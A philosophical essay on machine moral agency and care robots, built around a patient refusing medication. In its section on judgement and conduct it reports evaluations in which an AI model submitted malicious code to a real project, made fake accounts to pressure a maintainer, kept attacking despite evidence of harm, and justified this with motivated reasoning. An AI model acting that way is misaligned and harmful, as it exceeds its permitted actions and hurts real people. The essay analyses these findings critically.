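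A critic can accept this but deny that it tells us much about robots. The second carer acts for a *bad* reason, whereas a robot, on this view, acts for no reason. Nobody objects that a smoke alarm has no concern for the family it wakes. The conclusion is also limited to "one respect", and a patient might happily accept that deficiency in exchange for fewer missed doses. Purves and colleagues wrote about machines that kill, where it seems especially important that somebody understands the reasons for and against. They hoped their objections would not also condemn unarmed autonomous machines.

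Some of what people want from care, though, is partly a matter of why the carer acts, just as an apology is hardly an apology if the speaker does not mean it. A nurse who leaves the tablet in its packet because Mrs Pryce has decided not to take it is respecting her decision. A robot does not respect anyone when it leaves the tablet there because a score has fallen below a threshold, though its designers may have shown respect if they chose that threshold out of regard for people's right to refuse.

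Human reasoning supports a machine's choices most strongly when the designers foresaw the kind of case that came up, and this support weakens as the system makes more choices that nobody anticipated. The machine's own inability to reason about what to do therefore matters little when it times a reminder. It matters more when the machine decides, on grounds it learned by itself, to disregard a particular refusal.

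Reasons also affect reliability. The carer who hopes for a legacy will go home as soon as she hears that the man has changed his will, while the one who stays because he is frightened will stay as long as he is. Reliability is a separate concern from Purves and colleagues' conclusion, which would hold even for a perfectly reliable machine. Researchers can investigate reliability by changing the facts of a case and seeing whether a system's choice changes with them.

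### What tests of language models can reach

Such tests bear on only some of the premises. Robson holds that practical reasoning grows out of a life of giving and receiving care. Sparrow holds that a dilemma belongs to a particular person, and Purves and colleagues argue that a correct decision can lack something if it was not made for the right reasons. These are claims about what reasoning and morality are, so their defenders could accept that a machine had scored perfectly and still deny that the test had measured either one.

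The claims that machines cannot reproduce good moral judgement or pick out what matters in a situation can be tested, because they predict how machines will perform. The claim that machines cannot act for reasons can be only partly tested. An experiment can show whether a model's choices depend on the morally relevant facts, but not whether the model believes or wants anything.

The simplest experiment is to show people a chatbot's moral advice and ask them how good it is. High ratings would count against the idea that machines produce only crude, rule-bound answers, but they measure how the advice strikes a reader. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them *on the basis of* morally relevant considerations.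 Such ratings do not separate the two. The paper argues that competence is critical for predicting what a model will do and for deciding how far the public should trust it.

Mrs Pryce's case can be used to test for this distinction. A model asked about her refusal on the second morning might recommend respecting it because she understands the risk. A tester could then change the time to evening and have her ask when her late husband will be home. If the model still gave the same recommendation for the same reason, it was probably repeating a formula about autonomy. The tester could also change her name or the colour of the packet, which should not affect the answer. A model with moral competence would pass both kinds of test, but one that had only learned many sensible sentences about refusals might fail both.

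Existing tests do not yet establish competence, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's co-authors works. He and his colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, want better evidence before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as allocating organ transplants. Their argument applies equally to allocating hours of home care.

*MoReBench* (2025) partly shifts the focus from verdicts to reasoning. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios. In some, an AI system advises a person, and in others it has to decide for itself. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about these cases should include or avoid, such as identifying the relevant considerations, weighing the trade-offs and ending with a recommendation that someone could act on, so a model gains or loses marks for how it reaches an answer. A further 150 examples test whether a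 model can reason within five major ethical theories.

Larger models did not reliably do better, and scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict scores on moral reasoning. This matters to buyers of care robots because a manufacturer may well advertise the general ability of the model inside. The models also favoured some moral theories over others, including Jeremy Bentham's style of utilitarianism, which judges an act by how much happiness it produces. A robot that favoured this theory might give too little weight to a refusal that makes the patient worse off. The models that *MoReBench* tested are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

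The benchmark is also limited, like most tests of this type, because whoever wrote the scenario has already picked out the facts that matter. A model given the sentence "Mrs Pryce, who has early dementia but understands the risk, refuses her antibiotic" does not have to do most of the work that requires moral sensitivity. A robot in her kitchen would have to find those facts among details such as the sound of the radio, a half-eaten breakfast and a remark about the weather. As with Moor's test, the written reasoning may not be what produced the verdict.

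Rewording a case is another way to find out what an answer depends on. A 2025 essay published by FASPE, which runs programmes in professional ethics, argues that chatbots should be judged on "ethical consistency", meaning that a model's position stays coherent when the wording or point of view of a dilemma changes slightly, or when the user pushes back. Mrs Pryce's daughter might ask, "Should you tell me if Mum stops her tablets?" Mrs Pryce might ask, "Will you keep this between us?" Both questions are about whether the model should tell the daughter. A model that said yes to both would have no view about Mrs Pryce's privacy and would just be agreeing with whoever spoke last.

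A model whose answers change with the wording of a question may still have some grasp of the relevant considerations, and people's moral judgements also shift with framing. But such a model is a poor choice for settling disputes between a patient and her family, who will rarely describe the situation in the same words.

### The gap between judgement and conduct

All these tests examine what a model writes when someone asks it a moral question. Practical reasoning also includes acting on the result, and the most detailed evidence of how models act comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a test the institute ran in July 2026, during which Anthropic's AI model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

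Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation to find out what the model's conduct depended on. They summarised the record of its work up to just before it submitted the code, using the kind of summary that models routinely use to keep track of long tasks. Into this summary they inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was working on the real internet. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

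Once Mythos 5 had been given about four pieces of added information, on average, its answers more often than not described the attack as harmful and outside the rules of the test. Yet even with all 16 pieces, it went on with the attack in every run the researchers observed.

They then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition had a large effect, even though evidence of harm to a real person had made no difference. This counts against the idea that the model was acting on moral reasons, since the harm is the reason for the prohibition.

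The model's written reasoning, which the researchers could read, supports the same conclusion. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and often gave bad reasons. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was himself an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid justifications, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning". Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

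Six of the seven models compared, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. The exception, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its restraint is hard to interpret because its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment.

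Anthropic's replays suggest that the model responded to information about harm while it was still choosing a plan, but barely at all afterwards. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that an explicit warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes beforehand, cut the share of runs in which it started an attack from 83 to 13 per cent. Once an attack was under way, the model gave it up unprompted in only 2 per cent of replays, and in just 5 per cent when shown proof that it was dealing with real developers. The company calls this effect "momentum", because the model treated its chosen strategy as already approved in its own progress notes.

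A gap between judgement and conduct does not by itself show that something cannot reason about what to do. Aristotle discussed people who know what they ought to do and fail to do it. They remain moral agents, and others blame them precisely because they knew better. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a less human explanation for the model's behaviour, which is that its training in good conduct may carry over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. If so, its moral answers and its actions come from only loosely connected habits, and it would be a mistake to treat the answers as the beliefs behind the actions.

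The findings give reason to doubt that a model will act well because it answers moral questions well. They do not support the philosophers who think that no machine could ever reason about what to do, since one model's failure is little evidence about later models. They also do not show how often such conduct occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the original misconduct in nine of 43 test runs, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, and breaking into computers is very different from caring for people.

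The experiment could still serve as a pattern for testing care robots. Suppose a robot has spent twenty minutes trying to persuade Mrs Pryce to take her antibiotic, with two reminders, a glass of water and an offer to ring her daughter. She now says, clearly and for the first time, that she has thought about the infection and does not want the tablet. If a tester then asks the robot whether it should respect an informed refusal, it will probably say yes. A more useful test would be to let the robot carry on and count how often it offers the tablet again. The manufacturer could also add a firm instruction to stop after a clear refusal, which may well work better than leaving the robot to infer this from the facts. But if the instruction failed as often as it did with Mythos 5, the robot would ignore about one clear refusal in eight.

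## Arguments from consciousness, feeling and self-government

Suppose the manufacturer fixed that fault, so that Mrs Pryce's robot stopped after every clear refusal and could explain why. Some philosophers would still deny that it was a moral agent, because they think it lacks something other than reasoning. They point to its absence of feeling, its lifeless body, how it got its values, or whose purposes it serves.

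### Blame that nobody can feel

Himma's main conditions for moral agency are free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. A language model at least appears to meet the second. Neither condition explicitly requires consciousness, but in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* he thinks it reasonable to hold that both presuppose it. He adds that only conscious beings can sensibly be held accountable, since it is irrational to praise or censure something that cannot feel pride or shame.

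This is right about one use of blame, since scolding a robot is pointless. But people also blame to settle what happened. If a care-home manager tells Mrs Pryce's daughter that the night nurse was wrong to leave her mother on the floor, the judgement can be correct even if the nurse never hears of it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, makes a similar distinction. Praise that aims to make someone happy would be wasted on a being without feelings, but that being might still deserve praise if it did the right thing for the right reason. Himma would need a further argument to show that such a being could not deserve praise.

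### Whether harm must be felt to be understood

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, tries to supply one. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a zombie that gives to charity and betrays its friends just as people do, without ever feeling empathy or remorse. She asks whether it could be a moral agent, and thinks the answer also settles the matter for algorithms, which already make some of the decisions people make. Her argument turns on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain:

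- Understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is like.
- A being that feels nothing cannot value anything. Its "values" are items on a list, perhaps with numbers attached.
- A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, so it cannot be morally responsible.
- Algorithms feel nothing, and are therefore not moral agents.

Véliz does not require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour. But if a zombie that has never felt any pain steps on your foot, and moves when you say it hurts, she doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave.

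Véliz also thinks that only a sentient being can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. If she is right, Moor's explicit ethical agents would have to be full ethical agents, and Misselhorn's functional moral agents could not exist. Véliz's support for this claim is weaker. In her example, an engineer tells a robot never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, and the robot then refuses to vaccinate children. This repeats the argument about rules and has little to do with feeling, since a person who feels a great deal of pain can also follow a bad rule.

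Véliz's claim that you can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it by giving it good reasons, has also dated. People now argue with language models every day and often get them to change their answers. She could still say that the words alter the output without the model recognising them as reasons, but whether it recognises them is the point in dispute.

Semler replies by distinguishing phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which means that information is available for memory and reasoning. A moral agent needs access consciousness, Semler agrees, but can have four central capacities without feeling anything:

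- **Intentional action.** Believing that Switzerland is a country feels like nothing in particular, yet it gets a traveller to pack her passport. Wanting a marker pen to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either.
- **Moral concepts.** Someone who had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what people do.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** An agent must notice what matters, treat it as counting for or against an action, and be ready to decide differently if the facts change.
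- **Moral understanding.** This includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case.

Mrs Pryce refuses her antibiotic partly because the last course made her sick. A robot has never felt sick, but it could still know that nausea stops people eating, that they take trouble to avoid it, and that Mrs Pryce minds it more than the risk of infection. It is hard to name a fact about her refusal that the robot would necessarily miss. A nurse who had once been sick on the same drug might understand this reason sooner, but she might also give it too much weight if her own nausea had been worse than Mrs Pryce's.

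Véliz's claim about valuing is harder to answer. Semler says that moral motivation cannot depend on feelings, because most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure. But Véliz's claim does not depend on that idea. A daughter who sits up all night with her mother is not doing it for a pleasant sensation, yet her concern for her mother seems to be something she feels. A machine without feelings could have concern if concern is only a state that steers behaviour, but not if concern has to be felt. Semler favours an account of desire based on its function, which a follower of Véliz can reject.

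Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler intends it to shift the burden of proof to those who think moral agency requires consciousness. It does not show that any present machine is a moral agent.

### People with reduced empathy

Both sides cite evidence from people with unusual emotions. According to Semler, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate and judge morally, and that empathy is therefore not necessary for moral agency. Elisa Aaltola objected that "empathy" covers both working out what someone else feels (cognitive empathy) and sharing the feeling (affective empathy). According to the research she relied on, autistic people have low cognitive and high affective empathy, whereas psychopaths have the opposite pattern. Since psychopaths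 are the ones with the moral deficit, Aaltola concluded that moral agents need affective empathy.

Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. They can report what other people think is wrong without feeling any conviction about it, and she doubts that they are full moral agents. She also cites evidence that those who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. Semler answers that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or that their problems may come from poor rational self-control.

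All of these people have some feelings, so their cases cannot settle whether a being without any could be a moral agent. The cases are still a reason for caution about the criteria, because descriptions of a group fit many of its members badly, and a rule that required a particular emotional make-up could cast doubt on the standing as moral agents of people who reason well about right and wrong.

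### Living bodies and social feelings

In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, Sharkey (2017) comments on a British principle for roboticists that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. She agrees with the principle but thinks it needs reasons. She takes one from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the chemistry of attachment in mammals. Hormones such as oxytocin extend an animal's concern for its own safety to its young and other kin. Mammals also feel a kind of social pain when others exclude them or disapprove of them. Sharkey adds that some mammals appear to have a sense of fairness, citing an experiment in which capuchin monkeys stopped cooperating after seeing another monkey get a better reward for the same work.

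A robot, by contrast, does not mind what happens to it. Removing one of its wheels would cause it no pain or worry, and Sharkey thinks that something with no concern for its own body is unlikely to develop concern for anyone else's.

Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, reconstructs Sharkey's position as follows:

1. Explicit moral agency requires emotions directed at other people and oneself, such as sympathy, shame and resentment.
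2. Only something made of living biological material can have these emotions.
3. Robots cannot be made of living biological material.
4. Robots therefore cannot have explicit moral agency.

He thinks the emphasis on biology distracts from the real claim, which is about emotion. He also doubts the second premise. Living creatures are extremely complicated biochemical machines, and modern biology has found no life force that separates them from everything else, so he sees no reason why only they could have emotions.

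Churchland's account explains how concern for others arose in mammals, but it cannot show that concern could arise in no other way. The third premise is also uncertain, because engineers might one day build robots partly out of living cells. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, considers a more cautious "Organic view", on which computer-controlled humanoids are *unlikely* to be sentient however advanced their information processing becomes. Evidence could still change that conclusion.

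Sharkey finds it hard to rule out that somebody could train or raise a robot to be moral. Her scepticism rested partly on the lack of any convincing example of a robot with a good general understanding of right and wrong. In 2017 the examples included robots programmed to keep other robots from falling into a hole. Language models have since weakened this part of her case, though the cybersecurity tests show that their conduct can fall far short of their answers.

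She applied her argument to care. A robot looking after older people might have to decide when to pass on personal information, or when to stop someone doing something risky. She would not let it make such decisions, mainly because she thinks it would probably make them badly. This prediction about performance could turn out to be false even if robots never feel anything.

### An engineered character

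Hakli and Mäkelä see a problem with arguments that robots lack some ability, because engineers can reply that they will build it into the next model. They therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that robots might have consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their own values. Even then, they argue, robots might not be responsible for what they do, because of how they acquired these capacities.

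They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that autonomy, or self-government, depends partly on a person's history. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has thought over for years. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant respect.

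On his account, the problem is that Beth's values are compelled. She cannot get rid of them or greatly weaken them, and she did not arrange this herself. Hakli and Mäkelä find the same problem in robots. A robot must have some goal, such as a reward to maximise, before it will do or learn anything. Its makers install this goal, and the robot cannot discard it. The robot may learn things that surprise them, but the goal still guides its learning. They conclude that the robot is not responsible for conduct that results from this goal.

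However, people don't choose their first values either, but get them from genes and parents. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only some kinds of outside shaping destroy autonomy. They describe a boy who takes on the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They find it hard to imagine a robot doing the same.

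A normally raised child is a better comparison, because she is neither brainwashed nor brought up by a tyrant. Her parents teach her to share and to tell the truth before she can judge whether she should. She has no considered values yet for them to override, so in this respect she is more like the robot than like Beth. But her parents also teach her to ask for reasons, and by fifteen she will probably use that skill to question what they taught her. The robot is like Beth in that other people chose its central values and it cannot drop them.

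Mele would not excuse the robot's makers merely because the robot had no earlier character to override. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with values it can never shed, and says that these values are compelled too. But he also says that compulsion need not come from an agent, so evolution could be a source of it. Many people could not shed their fear of pain or their love for their children if they tried. If this does not make them less responsible, it is probably because they can revise enough of their other values. A robot that could do the same would seem to be in the same position. Beth's case still suggests that history matters, but much of the difference between the robot and the child comes from the ability to revise values, which engineers might also try to build.

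People might not want to buy a care robot that can govern itself. Podschwadek (2017) observes that an artificial moral agent that questioned its own moral framework would fail to act reliably by moral standards. A family wants a robot that is firmly committed to not hurting their mother, and would be unlikely to welcome one that might question that commitment and change its priorities. Manufacturers may therefore decide, for commercial reasons, not to build self-governing care robots even if they become able to.

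In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä also reject the idea that a person and a robot can form a joint agent in which the robot is partly responsible. They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. On this view, a nurse who acts on a robot's alert would not share responsibility with the robot.

### Purposes that come from other people

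Johnson argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers lack an "intending to act". Suppose John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun, but only John shoots. In Johnson's view, the difference is that John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom. She holds that computers have no such freedom. Some of them may be unpredictable in a deep sense, but nobody can know whether they are unpredictable in the way that makes humans free. This is a fair reason for doubt, but it does not justify her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, since they might be unpredictable in that way.

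Her account of what computers do have is more useful. They are directed at things in the world because a designer built them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and a user set them to work. A landmine that kills a child years after a war acts without anyone's help at that moment, but it differs from a falling rock because a designer made it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. Johnson says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and gets better at breaking into them. If its designer and user no longer know exactly how it works, this only means they have taken a risk.

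Sharkey borrows an example from Johnson and Keith Miller. Someone who holds a door open for a person carrying a parcel has done something kind, but an automatic door that opens for the same person has not.

A care robot's user can be hard to identify. Mrs Pryce lives with hers, but her daughter may have chosen the settings and a council may be paying for it. When the robot messages the daughter against Mrs Pryce's wishes, it is carrying out somebody's purpose, and asking whose purpose it is is probably more helpful than asking what the robot intended.

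A purpose that starts as someone else's can become one's own. Parents may raise a daughter to look after them in old age, and she may come to want this herself. Johnson can say that the daughter made the purpose her own by freely adopting it, but then Johnson's claim that no computer could ever do this depends once more on a mysterious kind of freedom. Johnson also observes that people build and deploy today's robots to serve human purposes, and this observation doesn't depend on any theory of freedom.

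### Responsibility for behaviour alone

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from what people actually require of one another before they praise or blame. This approach follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who explained responsibility through reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Gogoshin finds that people require much less than philosophers suppose. They cannot see each other's motives, and they rarely ask someone why he behaved well. Praise and blame mostly train behaviour, through the pleasure of approval and the pain of disapproval.

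For example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match, and his friend resents it. The man already had a reason to keep his promise, because breaking it was wrong whether or not his friend found out. The resentment gives him a second reason, which is to avoid feeling resented again. If he keeps his promises from then on, nobody can tell which reason motivates him.

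Gogoshin concludes that moral responsibility, in the sense our practices track, requires only the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms demand. Humans need to be sensitive to praise and blame to acquire that capacity. Robots might not need this sensitivity, because designers could build compliance in, although they could also make a robot that learned from disapproval. If robots that reliably follow moral rules are feasible, they would therefore be responsible in this limited sense, but they would still lack moral autonomy, which involves being moved by moral reasons themselves.

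Gogoshin accepts some of this position's limits. A robot cannot feel guilt or benefit from forgiveness, so blaming it would leave an injured person unsatisfied. Gogoshin suggests that institutions should make amends instead, as they should for people who cannot answer for what they did.

Other difficulties are more serious. People judge by behaviour largely because it is the best evidence they have, and they change their minds when they get better evidence. They would think differently of the carer at the dying man's bedside, for example, if they learned that the carer was hoping for an inheritance. Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsibility, which oddly implies that the worse someone behaves, the weaker the case for holding them responsible.

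In care, learning from disapproval also has the drawback that it only works with people who can express it. A robot might help two neighbours in a care home to eat. If one complains whenever it hurries her, it learns to slow down for her, but it keeps hurrying the other, who can no longer speak. A human carer who responded only to praise and blame would do the same. The resident who can't speak needs someone who would be patient with him even though he can't complain.

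### How much each argument assumes

The arguments can be ranked by how much they assume, from least to most. Johnson appears twice because her claim about today's machines is much more modest than her claim about all possible machines.

| Argument | What it assumes | If machines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson on makers and users | People build and deploy robots for purposes of their own | Still true of any manufactured robot, but a robot might also acquire purposes of its own |
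| Himma on blame | Only something that can feel blame can be accountable | Lapses if machines become conscious in the right way |
| Véliz on harm | Understanding harm and valuing anything both require feeling | Loses its main premise if machines can feel pleasure and pain |
| Sharkey, as Danaher reads her | Moral agency requires social emotions, and only living things have them | The claim about emotion lapses if machines have emotions; the claim about biology rules out all machines that are not alive |
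| Hakli and Mäkelä on history | Mele's theory of autonomy is right, and engineering counts as manipulation | Survives almost any new ability, except perhaps the ability to shed installed values |
| Johnson on freedom | Humans have a kind of freedom that no computer could have | Does not lapse |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Almost no advance in engineering would refute the arguments in the bottom two rows, but only because they rest on disputed theories of autonomy and free will. Someone who rejects those theories has no reason to accept that machines can never be moral agents.

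Himma's and Véliz's arguments could stop applying to machines without anyone being able to tell. Véliz admits that she cannot prove that an algorithm feels nothing, just as she cannot prove it of a rock, and she leaves it to those who believe in machine sentience to make their case. Behaviour alone would not prove sentience, since a manufacturer can train a robot to say it is sorry whether or not it feels anything. Self-government is easier to check. If the manufacturer of Mrs Pryce's robot can change the robot's priorities with a software update, and the robot has no say, it does not govern itself.

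## Whether something that is not a moral agent may still decide

Even if Mrs Pryce's robot does not govern itself, it might still choose well. The conclusion that machines should not decide how to care for people therefore needs more than the claim that they cannot reason ethically. In full, the argument is:

1. Machines cannot reason ethically.
2. Care-arrangement decisions need ethical reasoning.
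3. Only something capable of ethical reasoning should make a decision that needs it.
4. Machines should therefore not make care-arrangement decisions.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is plausible for today's machines if it means that they do not act for moral reasons of their own, but less certain if it means that they cannot pick the right option. Even if it is true in both senses, the other two premises are open to objection.

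### Procedures that settle moral questions

Suppose a hospital has ten doses of a drug and thirty patients who need it equally. The staff can find no fair reason to prefer any of them, so they draw lots. The draw determines who gets treated and perhaps who lives, yet nobody thinks the box of numbered slips has to be capable of ethical reasoning. Emergency departments similarly rank waiting patients by adding up points for pulse, breathing and blood pressure. When a parliament fixes a pension age, that age determines when millions of people qualify, without anyone judging their cases individually.

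These cases look like counterexamples to the third premise. A defender can reply that the staff, who can reason ethically, made the decision when they chose to draw lots, and the slips decided nothing. That is a fair description, but it applies equally to a program. If people can decide by using a lottery, they can also decide by using software, and a program that sets someone's care hours then breaks no rule about who may decide. If the program does count as the decision-maker, so does the box of slips, and the third premise is false.

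The second premise is ambiguous in a similar way. Decisions about care arrangements may require somebody to reason ethically, but not necessarily at the moment of decision. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas describes healthcare robots along these lines in his part of a joint paper, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Such a robot establishes the facts and follows rules for what to do when facts of that kind hold. Its programmers derive the rules from ethical principles, which the robot itself does not use.

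The third premise has a better defence. A clerk who looks up care hours in a table is usually not reasoning ethically, but she could. If the table gives two hours a week to a man who cannot get out of bed, she can see that something has gone wrong and ring her manager. The philosopher Andreas Matthias similarly argued that a soldier can refuse an immoral order, whereas a military robot cannot question the constraints installed in it. On this view, the ability to reason ethically matters because it can be used when the procedure goes wrong.

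The clerk's capacity for ethical reasoning is useful only if her employer lets her use it. A clerk who may never make exceptions protects the man in bed no better than a program would, and perhaps less well than a program whose odd results go to someone with the authority to change them. So this defence supports a weaker premise, that somebody capable of ethical reasoning should be able to notice and correct a bad decision. Discretion also has drawbacks. The hospital drew lots partly to keep judgement out, since a doctor who chose the ten patients herself might favour one who reminded her of her father.

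### When the reasoning can come first

Sometimes the only ethical reasoning a decision needs is the choice of a procedure in advance. The people who choose the procedure must know roughly which cases will come up, someone must be able to record the relevant facts reliably, and the choosers must be able to defend the procedure to the people who lose by it. The lottery does well on all three conditions. The thirty patients are alike in every way that matters, and those who lose can see that nobody slighted them. A lottery would be a ridiculous way to decide whether Mrs Pryce takes her antibiotic, because she is not competing with anyone for it and what matters most is what she wants.

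A fixed rule is only partly suited to allocating hours of home care. A council with a limited budget has to compare people, and a rule treats two people with the same needs alike even if one has a daughter who presses harder for care. But a rule might grant six hours a week to people who can wash and dress themselves and fourteen to people who cannot. If an assessor visits Mrs Pryce at ten in the morning, when she can do both, she will get six hours. By evening she can do neither, but the form has no place to record that her abilities change during the day.

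The council may have reasoned very well about people whose abilities stay the same, but its reasoning does not cover her, because her abilities change. Someone now has to make a new judgement about her particular case, asking what the rule was for and whether she should count as a person who can dress herself. The council could add a question about evenings, but the form would then not fit the next person in some other way.

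The moral weight of a decision is therefore a poor guide to whether a procedure can settle it. Granting hours of care is a weightier decision than blocking a door, but a rule can settle more of it, because sharing out a budget requires comparing people with one another. Whether to block a door depends on where the particular person is going and why.

A more defensible version of the argument would rule out only machine decisions that need fresh ethical judgement. Machines could still apply a procedure to the kinds of case its designers had in mind. But somebody must spot the cases the designers did not foresee. In most public services, the person affected does this by complaining. A woman who is confused every evening may not remember in the morning that there is anything to complain about, and a program that processes only the form cannot detect the problem.

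### Keeping robots out

Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, draws a similar line. She thinks a situation calls for a morally competent decision-maker if it is ambiguous, depends on context and has no single correct answer. A cash machine does not need moral competence to pay out the right sum, but a robot carer would need it to decide which of an old person's activities to help with and which to prevent, and a robot bartender would need it to judge whom to serve.

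Engineers could try to build ethical robots, or people could keep robots out of roles that demand moral competence. Sharkey sees some value in both but considers the second more responsible, largely because robots at the time could do so little. When Alan Winfield and colleagues programmed a robot to keep others from falling into a hole, it sometimes dithered if two headed there at once, because nobody had given it a way to choose between them. Vanderelst and Winfield later found that they could program a robot to mislead a second robot, which stood in for a human, just as they could program it to help.

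Sharkey would describe such work as safety engineering. She fears that calling machines "ethical" encourages people to hand them sensitive decisions and forget who is responsible for the results.

Sharkey was judging machines that each handled one narrow situation. Language models can discuss almost any situation, which weakens both this argument and her argument about moral agency.

She also sets aside systems that receive their information off-line, such as a medical adviser, because they do not have to interpret a social situation as it unfolds. This exception is awkward for care. A program that calculates hours of care from a completed form works off-line, but there is no single correct number of hours, and the assessor already had to interpret the situation when filling in the form.

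Coeckelbergh, in *Artificial Agents, Good Care, and Modernity*, would likewise accept machines in care as tools but not as "care agents" that take over essential responsibilities. He adds that much human care already resembles machine work, because institutions split it into small tasks and process patients like products. He would rather reform health care than make machines more ethical. His complaint is a useful check on the argument about machines, because staff can stop reasoning about the people they serve even where there are no robots.

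### Dividing up an activity

Robots may not need to be kept out of a whole role if they can safely take over part of it. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, call an activity goal-directed if its point is a result outside the activity, and practice-oriented if its point lies largely in doing it. Driving to the shops is usually goal-directed, because the point is to get there. An evening with friends is practice-oriented, since exchanging the same news by post would miss the point. On their "nature-of-activities approach", a robot may take over the goal-directed part of a care activity as long as it does not also take over the practice-oriented part.

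Lifting a patient from bed to wheelchair can be described as transport or as care. As transport, it requires the right angle, speed and force, and a machine might do it more safely than a person. But a carer also makes eye contact, checks the patient's physical condition and builds the trust that will later help him to be honest about his symptoms. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe regard both descriptions as legitimate and would generally let the patient choose between them. He might prefer a machine so that he can get up without waiting for anybody, or a carer for the company.

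They accept that a nursing home cannot always grant such preferences. They also warn that economic pressure could remove the choice, because institutions that have invested heavily in robots may use them on everyone.

The answer is clearer for collecting urine samples from children on chemotherapy, because the parts of this activity can be physically separated. Fetching the sample exposes the nurse to toxic drug residues and does not require her attention to the child. Van Wynsberghe has proposed a robot, the "wee-bot", to fetch it. The robot enters the bathroom only after the nurse has confirmed that she is there, and it reports to her when it comes out. She then chooses whether to send it to the laboratory with the sample or have it do the analysis itself. Van Wynsberghe holds that good care needs a moral agent who can take responsibility, and in this design the nurse is that agent.

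The approach also applies to decisions. Calculating Mrs Pryce's hours from a list of her needs is goal-directed, and software can do it. The visit to draw up that list is partly practice-oriented. Mrs Pryce may mention over tea that she has stopped going upstairs, and it matters to her that someone listens, whatever the result. A council could automate the calculation and keep the visit. Responding when she refuses a tablet is more like lifting, because hearing her reasons and working out what to do about them are part of the same conversation.

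The approach is less helpful for people with advanced dementia, who may be unable to say how they see an activity. Someone else then has to choose how to describe it, and that person may not be neutral, as when a manager has just bought a lifting robot.

### Whether to build machines that weigh moral reasons

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, disagree with engineers who would rather equip machines for moral decisions than keep them away from such decisions. The two authors define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation, beyond questions of safety, without real-time human input. In their view, a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home has to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to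 emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but it only advises the operator.

For dangerous machines, they recommend ordinary remedies, such as a guard on a lawnmower or limits on where people use it. They want a moratorium on selling robots that can supposedly reason about ethics. Nursing researchers quoted in Penn Almanac's *Nurses' Human Moral Agency Irreplaceable in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also want AI to support human moral deliberation without replacing it.

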